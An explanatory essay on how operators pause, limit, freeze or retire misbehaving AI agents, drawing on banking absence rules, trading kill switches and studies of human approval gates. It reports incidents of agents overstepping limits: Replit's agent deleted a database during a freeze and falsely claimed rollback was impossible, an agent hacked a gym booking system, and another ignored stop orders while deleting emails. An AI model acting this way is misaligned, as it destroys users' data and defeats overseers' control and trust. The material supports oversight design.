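# How operators pause misbehaving AI agents, and whether pausing is enough

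## What does it mean to pause an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through other software. While a chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, an agent can also look up the parcel, cancel the order and refund the customer. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for beginners, also excludes systems that only answer questions from its definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, adds that agents pursue complex goals over time with only limited or intermittent human oversight.

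A pause is any temporary stop after which someone decides whether to restart the agent, change it or retire it. When an agent misbehaves, its operator has to deal with it, and can pause it. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its work. It is often a different company from the AI developer, which trained the underlying model. For example, a shop can run its agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

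Someone has to prepare that stop in advance, because an agent may keep going where a person or conventional software would stop. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security staff, uses an invoice as an example. An employee who notices something odd can ask a manager, and conventional software stops when the input falls outside its rules. An agent interprets what it finds, chooses among its tools and may carry on at the speed of software.

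### What an agent consists of

In an invented example, an online shop's agent decides 7,200 refund requests a day, or 300 an hour. It normally gets 2% of them wrong, which is 6 mistakes an hour, or 144 a day. A real agent would also turn away some customers who deserved their money, but this example assumes that every mistake is a refund the shop should have refused. Each wrong refund costs the shop $40, so the agent's normal mistakes cost $240 an hour, or $5,760 a day.

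OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three core components of an agent: a model, tools and instructions. An agent used in a business usually also has a memory, credentials and a harness, which is the program that connects the other parts.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's refund policy as instructions, and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may be a reply to the customer or a call to a tool, such as the one that looks up orders. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, when an error occurs or when the harness reaches a maximum number of rounds. Temporal's *Basic Agentic Loop with Tool Calling*, a worked example for programmers, implements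 this as an ordinary Python loop that makes a new call to the model on each pass. The model only produces text, and the harness issues any refunds.

Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let the agent use an account or service. The refund agent needs them for the order database and the payment system. Its memory is whatever it carries over from earlier steps or earlier customers. Poor memory can do a good deal of damage. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* describes Luna, an agent that manages an experimental shop in San Francisco. The company Andon Labs gave Luna money, internet access, business tools and a corporate credit card, and Luna then forgot to schedule workers for opening day. Andon Labs counts this kind of forgetting among the main reasons Luna goes wrong.

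An operator can step in at any of these parts, but only some stops work without the model's cooperation. New instructions are quick to write but work only if the model follows them. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Jason Lemkin told Replit's coding agent to touch nothing during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent deleted his live database anyway, then told him that a rollback, which restores data to an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one and got his data back. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

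The other parts allow firmer stops. If the operator removes the payment tool, the harness has nothing to run when the model generates a payment request. If the operator revokes the payment credential, the payment system rejects the request. Ending the loop stops further calls to the model. Clearing the memory helps when it contains something harmful, and OpenAI lists influence that persists across tasks and users among the failures companies should test for. The operator can also replace the model.

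Some stops are automatic. A circuit breaker, for example, is a rule that stops or limits a system when a measured value crosses a threshold. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, advises builders to put one on every outside service an agent depends on, and gives 50% errors within 60 seconds as an example threshold.

The institution that holds an account can also stop an agent from using it, and the operator does not control that decision. *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026) reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks Muse, an agent from Meta, from moving Schwab clients' money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told Bloomberg TV that neither the firm nor the client could control the agent, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong. He said the number of agents Schwab detects and rejects each week is not yet in the hundreds.

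### From a single approval to retirement

Between leaving an agent alone and getting rid of it, an operator has a range of measures. From mildest to strongest, they are:

| Measure | What changes for the agent | The invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of single actions | Certain actions wait until a person agrees | A clerk confirms every refund above $100 |
| Lower limits | It still acts alone, on smaller sums or fewer cases | It pays at most $30 and sends the rest to staff |
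| Read-only access | It can look things up but change nothing | It drafts decisions, and staff make the payments |
| Account freeze | Its accounts and credentials stop working | The payment system and order database reject it |
| Full pause | It does no work at all | Staff take over all 300 requests an hour |
| Retirement | It does not come back | The shop closes its accounts and replaces it |

The mildest measure is to put a human in the loop, so that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters when the person does nothing. If a clerk has to approve each refund, no refunds go out while the clerk is at lunch. If the clerk's job is only to watch, the agent keeps making 300 decisions an hour during lunch, and at the normal rate 6 of them are wrong.

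One agent can work under both arrangements. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* describes an invoice agent that settles small discrepancies alone, passes unusual cases to a person and leaves changes to a supplier's bank details to a separate check outside its control. A single label such as "autonomous" or "human approved" would hide those differences. OpenAI suggests deciding which actions need a check by rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. For example, looking up an order would rate low, while paying out $400 would rate much higher.

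Operators have good reason to start with the mild measures near the top of the table. OpenAI advises security teams to revoke the narrowest authority that will contain the problem, because the agent can then keep doing useful work. ITPro likewise recommends that a process's owner be able to narrow an agent's permissions while investigating. But mild measures still leave risks. An agent with read-only access to customers' records may still disclose them through some other permitted channel, and nobody can undo a disclosure.

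OpenAI points out that stopping an agent's work and removing its authority are separate operations, so a full pause involves more than a longer account freeze. Ending a task may leave behind a token that another service still accepts, and work already under way may continue after a credential is revoked. A kill switch, meaning a control that stops a running system at once, therefore needs to cut off the agent's credentials as well. Any sub-agents the agent has started to do parts of its task also need to be stopped.

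A full pause also needs a fallback, either people or a simpler system, to take over the work. This is the expensive part for the refund shop, because customers keep sending 300 requests an hour whether or not the agent is running. Somebody must also have the power to order the pause. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro that every important workflow should have a named human owner with the authority to suspend it, and that a workflow without one shouldn't be running.

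Retirement is the only measure in the table that is not a pause, because nobody plans to restart the agent. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* gives an early example. In 2021 McDonald's and IBM began a trial of automated order-taking at drive-through restaurants. Customers posted the results on social media, including ice cream topped with bacon and orders for hundreds of chicken nuggets. McDonald's ended the trial after three years.

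### Three kinds of misbehaviour

"Misbehaving" covers several faults that call for different measures. The simplest is poor performance, where the agent does its assigned job badly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money over the month. Newer models and better oversight tools improved the results in Anthropic's offices, but this was apparently weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

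Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour or error rate away from what the operator tested and approved. The shop knew about the refund agent's 2% error rate and accepted it, so that rate is not drift. If it crept up to 5% over three months, that would be drift, and the errors would cost $14,400 a day instead of $5,760. Each wrong refund would look like one of the old mistakes, so only a comparison with earlier months would show that there were more of them.

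The word "drift" has other uses, which cause some confusion. Vanlightly uses it when an agent's picture of the world no longer matches the facts, which can happen within minutes. In his example, Google's Gemini CLI agent tried and failed to create a folder, registered the attempt as successful, and then destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one into the nonexistent folder. Others use the term "goal drift". Janet Bastiman, chief data scientist at Napier AI, warned ITPro against reading human motives into that phrase and recommended looking at observable behaviour, such as whether a system pursues a convenient measure at the expense of its real objective.

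An agent can also act competently but outside the authority its operator gave it. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it to avoid interrupting invoicing. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts. Neither a spending cap nor an error count would catch this.

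Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes a messier case from August 2026. An Australian user asked his AI assistant to get him a place in a morning class. The agent reportedly exploited a flaw in the booking software, reserved the class months ahead, which the gym does not allow, and removed a stranger from the waiting list. When the user asked it to reverse the removal, it replied that it could not. The story rests on the user's account and the agent's messages. Neither Anthropic, which Engadget names as the company behind the agent, nor the maker of the booking software responded to requests for comment. If the story is accurate, the agent did what the user wanted but also took actions he had no right to request.

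Operators should choose a measure according to the fault. Lower limits reduce the harm a clumsy agent can do, but they do much less about an agent that uses a permitted tool for a forbidden purpose. Removing the tool or the credential is more reliable in that case. Sometimes the operator's own change is to blame, and stopping the agent is unnecessary. Olive, the AI agent of the supermarket chain Woolworths, began to mention its "mother" to customers after the company tried to make it more personable. According to CX Foundation (2026), Woolworths quickly reversed the change, though complaints about the agent's quality continued.

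### "Freeze" and "vacation"

"Freeze" is a common security term. An account freeze disables the accounts and credentials an agent uses to act, without deleting the agent, just as a company might lock the account of an employee whose password had leaked. OpenAI uses the related terms "suspension" and "revocation" for agents in the same way. A suspension should stop new credentials from being issued, end the affected tasks and sessions, and alert the other systems that rely on them.

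"Vacation" is an informal term, with no settled technical meaning, for a period in which an agent stops working, others take over its tasks, and someone examines its past work. The examination distinguishes a vacation from a plain full pause. The idea comes from employment practices, including the leave that banks require staff to take. CertMike's *Job Rotation and Mandatory Vacations*, a text for students of computer security, explains that employees who know someone else will soon take over their duties have less reason to commit fraud, and that the replacement is likely to discover any that exists. Discovery carries over fairly easily to AI agents, but deterrence may not, since it depends on the worker expecting an inspection and caring about the result.

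Searches of English-language sources up to October 2026 found no operator that had described putting a misbehaving AI agent on "vacation" or "leave". The nearest use comes from Conversica, which sells AI assistants for following up sales enquiries. Its *Holiday Optimization Toolkit* describes giving the assistant an out-of-office message while the customer's business is closed. Once the assistant is "back in the office", as Conversica puts it elsewhere, it picks up the conversation where it left off. This pause is not a response to suspected misbehaviour, and nobody checks the assistant's work. The product's "Vacation Days" setting is for human sales staff. In Deskpro's *Handling out of office agents*, a help page for customer-support teams, the "agent going on vacation" is also a person.

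People have applied other employment terms to AI as well. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, recalls that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees", then withdrew some of their "rights" after protests. Posey (2025) asks whether a manager could fire an agent or put it on probation. A public-relations firm in Manchester had already done something like both when it took on an AI "digital marketing manager" named Aimee for a two-week trial and let it go after it agreed to come to work drinks, according to HR Grapevine's *'I'll mark my calendar'* (2023).

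ITPro warns that calling an agent a colleague can suggest that it has its own judgement and responsibility, though calling it an ordinary tool can hide how much it can do across several systems. If the refund shop sent its agent on "vacation", the agent would not rest or reflect. Any benefit would have to come from staff deciding refunds in the meantime and reviewing the old ones.

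## How were people and trading programs suspended before AI agents?

Bank supervisors wrote down the idea behind an agent's "vacation" decades ago. In 1996 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises many of the country's banks, issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (SR 96-37) after "significant trading losses caused by illegal activities". The letter tells banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The employee may not do the job in person or electronically during that time, and another employee must do it. The Federal Reserve revised the guidance in October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

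The reasoning is that most frauds require the wrongdoer to be continually present. Suppose a clerk pockets a customer's $500 payment. He hides the gap by crediting that customer with the next customer's $500, then covers the second gap with a third payment, and so on. When someone else takes over his desk, that person credits the next payment to the correct account, and the last customer in the chain asks where her $500 went.

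In an attachment to the letter, the Federal Reserve sets several conditions for the absence. It must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, since a false entry may cause no trouble until a payment falls due. The bank must cut off the clerk's remote access, or he could go on covering the gap from home. Colleagues must not carry out his instructions, because he could phone one and ask for the same entries. Someone independent should also monitor the transactions he normally handles.

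The Federal Reserve's guidance on required absences mainly covers people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books. Traders and wire-transfer staff need particular attention, especially those who also reconcile accounts and so check their own work. A bank can rotate staff between jobs instead of sending them on leave, and managers can grant exceptions if they document them and tell the internal auditors. The Federal Reserve calls required absences "just one element" of adequate control. It gives no figures on how many frauds they have uncovered, so the argument for them is based on how frauds usually work.

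### What carries over to an AI agent

Some of these conditions apply directly to AI agents. Cutting off remote access corresponds to disabling the agent's credentials. The ban on relayed instructions has a less obvious parallel, because an agent can pass on instructions through its saved memory. If the refund agent has saved a note that a certain customer's claims are always genuine, and its replacement reads it, the paused agent's judgment still determines that customer's refunds.

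An absence can also show what other people and systems depend on. For example, the refund agent might have been correcting misspelt addresses whenever it opened an order, though nobody asked it to and no report mentions it. The shop would learn of this when the agent stopped and parcels started coming back. Even if the agent's logs recorded every correction, they might not show that the warehouse relied on them.

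The closest equivalent to the clerk's fraud doesn't require a dishonest agent. Suppose a shop's agent sometimes pays a refund twice, then finds and reverses the duplicates each evening before the shop totals its accounts. The totals look right as long as the agent keeps working. If the shop stops it at noon, that morning's duplicates stay in the accounts and somebody notices. The same would happen if the agent were hiding its mistakes on purpose, so the shop can find the fault without first working out what the agent intended.

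The two-week length matters less than the condition that pending transactions clear. If the shop's payment provider reports disputed refunds once a month, a two-week absence could end before any problem shows up. The shop would have to work out how long problems can take to appear and keep the agent suspended for at least that long.

Other benefits of human leave don't carry over to AI agents. After two weeks off, the refund agent has the same model and instructions, and if anything its memory is out of date. The prospect of leave is also unlikely to deter it from misbehaving. The shop could put the leave date in its instructions, but would have no particular reason to expect more careful work.

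A second copy of the same model is a poor replacement because it is not independent. If the agent accepts forged photographs of broken kettles, a copy with the same instructions will probably accept them too, and the shop will see no disagreement when it compares their decisions. A model from another developer gives a better check, though it may have learned from much of the same data and share some of the same weaknesses. Human clerks are more independent still, but they are expensive, and the shop receives 100,800 requests in two weeks.

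The shop could spend less by copying the banks that rotate their staff. It could give clerks a random tenth of the requests, or 720 a day, all year round and compare their error rate with the agent's. It could also have clerks decide last month's logged requests again while the agent keeps working. These cheaper checks find bad decisions, but they are much less likely to find the corrected addresses or the nightly reversals, which become apparent when the agent stops.

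### Planned outages and shutdown drills

Software teams also use forced absence. In one version, a team disables a colleague's accounts when she goes on holiday and changes any shared passwords she knew. If a nightly job runs under her personal account, it fails when her colleagues expect trouble and can trace the cause. Otherwise they might not discover the problem until the day she resigns. Restoring her access afterwards also makes the team decide which permissions she needs.

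Another version is the brownout, in which a company that plans to retire an old service first switches it off for an hour or so on announced dates. Anyone who still relies on the service finds out while the company can still switch it back on.

Ryan Greenblatt, who writes about keeping AI systems under control, proposes something similar for powerful AI in *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*. Engineers say a service has "three nines" of reliability if it works 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. One nine, or 90%, allows about 36 days. AI developers try to keep their best models available more than 99.9% of the time, but Greenblatt argues that less than 90% availability could be enough for the most important and dangerous uses. His main example is research done by AI systems. He estimates that making the systems unavailable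 on one randomly chosen day each week would slow the work by roughly a seventh, and probably a little less.

The argument is mostly about false alarms. A developer that promises 99.9% uptime can hardly stop its systems every time a monitor flags something odd, so it needs a monitor that rarely raises the alarm, and such a monitor will miss more real problems. A developer that can tolerate 10% downtime can stop for a few hours to investigate each alarm, even if many turn out to be false. It can also run shutdown drills, which Greenblatt compares to brownouts. Drills check that the shutdown procedure works and can reveal unknown uses of the AI that would fail badly in a real shutdown.

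Greenblatt reports no trial of the idea, and it suits research better than customer service. A laboratory can put off its work for a day, but the refund shop would still get 7,200 requests while its agent was offline. A commenter on the post thought that everyday AI tools should still aim for 99.99% or 99.999% uptime where a short outage would block a lot of useful work. The shop could run a one-hour drill instead, which would leave its staff with 300 requests.

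### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Absences and drills suit faults that build up over weeks, but trading firms also had to prepare for programs that could ruin them within hours. In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, took on positions that cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

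The program at fault was an order router called SMARS. It took a customer's order, the "parent", and sent it to the market as one or more "child" orders. The router also contained an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and didn't retest the function. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even after the parent was filled, if anything switched it on.

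In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which sent millions of child orders for 212 customer orders. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

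Before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

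Knight's technology team then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so incoming orders triggered it there too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the router would also have stopped the genuine customer orders going through it. A technician may not want to make that choice alone during a crisis, which is a good reason for the firm to make it beforehand. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but none on the router.

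### Limits before the trade

Knight had been breaking an existing rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, for about a year. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 and required brokers to comply from July 2011. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject an order if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker must directly control the financial checks and review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it. Because the checks must happen before the trade, the rule effectively ended "naked" access, in which customers sent unfiltered orders to an exchange through a broker's connection,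 according to *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers.

The refund shop could build the same checks into its payment system, where they would work whatever the agent did. At 300 requests an hour, a $100 cap on each refund would still let the agent pay out $30,000 an hour, so the shop would also need a limit on the total. It could refuse a second refund for the same order. These checks work because a refund, like a share order, has an amount and a reference number. An agent's e-mail to a customer has neither, so the same checks couldn't block a promise or an insult.

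The limits also have to be sensible. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failings by brokers, including unreasonable thresholds, temporary changes with no procedure for ending them, and too much reliance on separate controls that nobody considers together. A firm running several agents could easily make the last mistake if it checks only that each agent stays within its own limit.

### Kill switches in European trading rules

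A firm needs a way to cancel bad orders that get past the limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any trading venue. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it could not cancel only one algorithm's orders.

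ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a trading firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single switch, as long as one decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them at once. An operator whose agent works through a payment system, an e-mail account and a database could apply the same test. Each may need its own switch, but one person's decision should be enough to trigger all of them.

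Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used such a switch after 45 minutes, it would still have held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. The European Commission therefore also requires arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions. Firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing market disorder, and must test their arrangements every year.

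The same regulation requires a circuit breaker that automatically disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event. At its average rate of loss, Knight lost about $850,000 every five seconds. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk-control function that does not report to that trader must both watch the trading as it happens.

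ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, adds some expectations that would suit AI agents. When an algorithm splits an order into pieces, the firm should check the running total of the pieces against the original order, which could have caught Knight's runaway orders. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent, just as an operator should be able to stop its agent without waiting for the AI developer. ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, which is one way drift can begin.

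The briefing separates hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but can let the order through. An error at Citigroup's UK trading firm on 2 May 2022 showed why the difference matters. A trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled. That was less than 1% of what had got through, so the algorithm's slow pace probably helped limit the damage as much as any of the controls.

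The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the firm about £27.8 million. It found that the firm had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, and that its real-time monitoring escalated alerts too slowly. The trader was also able to override a pop-up without scrolling down to read all the warnings in it.

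## Does human approval catch an agent's mistakes?

The Citigroup trader could override the warnings about his own order. An approval gate gives that decision to somebody else. For this to work, the software must stop every action that needs approval, and the person must notice when something is wrong. Programmers have fairly good ways to stop the actions, but in several recent tests people have done badly at noticing the problems.

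### How an approval gate works

Suppose the refund agent tries to refund a customer $400 for a broken espresso machine, and the shop requires approval for anything above $100. The documentation of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes the sequence. First the model generates a call to the refund tool. Before running it, the harness checks the call against the shop's list of actions that need approval. This refund needs approval, so the harness saves the state of the run, including the conversation so far and the pending call, and waits.

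A clerk then receives the proposal, which gives at least the tool, the customer and the amount. The clerk also needs evidence, such as the customer's message, the photograph of the machine and the relevant line of the refund policy. The clerk can approve the refund, edit it to $300 or reject it with a reason. The harness then loads the saved state and either makes the payment or passes the refusal back to the model. The clerk can wait until the next morning to answer. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, written for programmers, explains that the operator can store the state and shut down the server in the meantime.

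*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a person denies a request. The refund agent might propose five payments of $80, each too small to need approval. So the clerk needs to be able to end the run as well as deny requests.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the major agent platforms have independently arrived at the same pattern, in which the agent pauses, shows a person the action it proposes, and resumes only after a decision is recorded. But the way a platform implements this check can weaken it. OpenAI's software lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of a run, so approving a $120 refund this way could also let through a later one for $4,000.

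LangChain's software checks the approval rule again when the run resumes. If the rule no longer requires approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer said no. This could happen at a shop that holds any refund above the day's average for approval, because the average may rise while the clerk is deciding. LangChain also warns that when a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the software may carry out the others but still list them as pending. A clerk who approves those refunds again would pay the customers twice.

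The operator must also decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. For agents that do security work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends failing closed, so the action doesn't happen if the review times out.

### Summer Yue's inbox

An approval gate works only if it is part of the software that carries out actions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, showed the risk of putting it only in the agent's instructions. She asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The same routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox, Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune*.

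Her real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness condenses the earlier part, a step called compaction. Compaction removed Yue's instruction, as she explained in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 pm she asked it from her phone what it was doing. By 6:03 she had sent three orders to stop, the last in capitals, but the agent carried on.

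Yue ran to the computer and ended the OpenClaw agent's processes by hand, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

Like Jason Lemkin's code freeze, Yue's orders were only instructions to the model. If she had set an approval rule in the harness, compaction could not have removed it, and the harness would have held the deletions for her approval regardless of what the model had lost from its context.

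Even a gate in the software has to cover the way the agent acts. Yue's agent deleted emails by running typed commands on her computer, so a gate on a separate "delete email" tool would have missed the deletions. OpenAI advises programmers to put checks next to the tool that carries out the action. OpenAI's general input checks apply only to the first agent in a chain, and its output checks only to the agent that gives the final answer, so a sub-agent in the middle could act without going through either. Yue could also have given the agent a credential that didn't allow deletion.

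### The cost of checking everything

If the refund shop had a person approve all 300 requests an hour, at two minutes each, it would need ten reviewers working without breaks, or thirty eight-hour shifts a day. At $25 an hour each, the reviewers would cost $250 an hour. The agent's normal mistakes cost $240 an hour, so review would cost more than it saved even if the reviewers caught every mistake.

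Requiring human approval for only the largest 10% of refund requests means reviewing 30 an hour, which is one reviewer's full workload. If mistakes are equally common among large and small requests, the reviewer would see 0.6 mistakes an hour. If the wrong refunds in this group average $160, catching them could save up to $96 an hour for $25 in wages, a much better return.

The other 270 requests an hour would go unchecked. They would contain about 130 mistakes a day, which would cost the shop $144 an hour. The shop might accept that loss, but a new fault could raise it without anyone noticing. For example, if the agent began to accept every claim below $30, the reviewer's queue of large refunds would look the same. Dishonest customers might also learn to keep their claims small. The agent's e-mails to customers would go unchecked too.

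The shop could cover part of this gap by giving five of the reviewer's 30 places to small requests chosen at random. The reviewer would then check 120 of these a day, which would normally contain two or three mistakes. If the reviewer found 24, the shop would know that something had changed.

### How well people review

In 2022, before many companies had agents to supervise, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often can't do what these policies ask of them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. Green argued that the policies can also do harm by making officials feel safe adopting a faulty system and by helping the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the results. He wanted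 agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Most evidence about agents now comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites Anthropic data showing that users approved 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97%.

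A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. At the refund shop, where 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of decisions and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, the shop would have to know how each handled the wrong decisions.

In an Anthropic test described on the blog of the software company Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands they encountered, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed so many. An automated classifier, a program that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

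Anthropic published these numbers while promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval, so an independent test would be more convincing. Refunds may also be easier to judge than computer commands. But if the shop's ten reviewers did no better than those testers, they would catch less than one of the six mistakes the agent makes each hour. That would save about $33 an hour, compared with $250 an hour in wages.

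Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the agent's tasks, and seven went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Some of these may have seemed welcome, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Without that call, the figure is still about a third. Twelve people let the agent read private messages, and twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

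The study is a single-author preprint, and its 18 decisions were probably too few to tire anyone. Participants had no real money or messages at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, one clerk could clear the shop's 300 hourly requests in 40 minutes, so a manager who measured only speed might conclude that the shop needed one reviewer instead of ten.

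Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, since reviewing its actions could mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script does. The analysis covers only reports of mishandled files, so it can't show how often user review prevented such mistakes.

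More approval prompts can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second has more oversight but a worse outcome, because the reviewer's attention runs out. This result comes from modelling, not from observing reviewers. Attackers could also deliberately cause approval fatigue, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary, according to Google DeepMind work cited in the Singapore Consensus.

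### When the agent is an "employee"

The name a company gives its agent may affect how carefully people check its work. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the consulting firm BCG gave human-resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. They told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. The documents were the same for every group.

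BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. The share of accountability for errors attributed to the managers fell by 9 percentage points, and the share attributed to the AI rose by 8.

The result is narrower than BCG's summary suggests. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* explains that the differences were not statistically significant across all 813 usable responses. A large difference appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. For them, calling the agent an "employee" rather than a "tool" reduced error detection by about 16%, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

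About 23% of the managers surveyed worked at such companies. If the same share completed the experiment, this subgroup had fewer than 200 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The finding is plausible, but the groups are so small that the experiment needs repeating.

Managers in the same subgroup were also more likely to ask someone else to check the "employee's" documents. Matthew Kropp of BCG told Rogelberg this was "passing the buck". If an operator responds to poor reviewing by adding a second reviewer, each reviewer could likewise rely on the other. Wiles told HCAMag that the agent's human owner should answer for its mistakes.

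### Fewer approvals and better reviewers

People seem to review an agent's plans more carefully than its requests to approve individual actions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it offers, compared with 3% of individual approval prompts. Some of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but they at least suggest that users read the plans. A refund agent could similarly ask a clerk to approve one plan to refund everyone who bought a faulty batch of kettles, instead of asking for approval of 200 separate refunds.

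Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them approving fewer individual steps but interrupting the agent more often. This approach can work if harm builds slowly enough for someone to step in, but Yue's emails disappeared too quickly for that.

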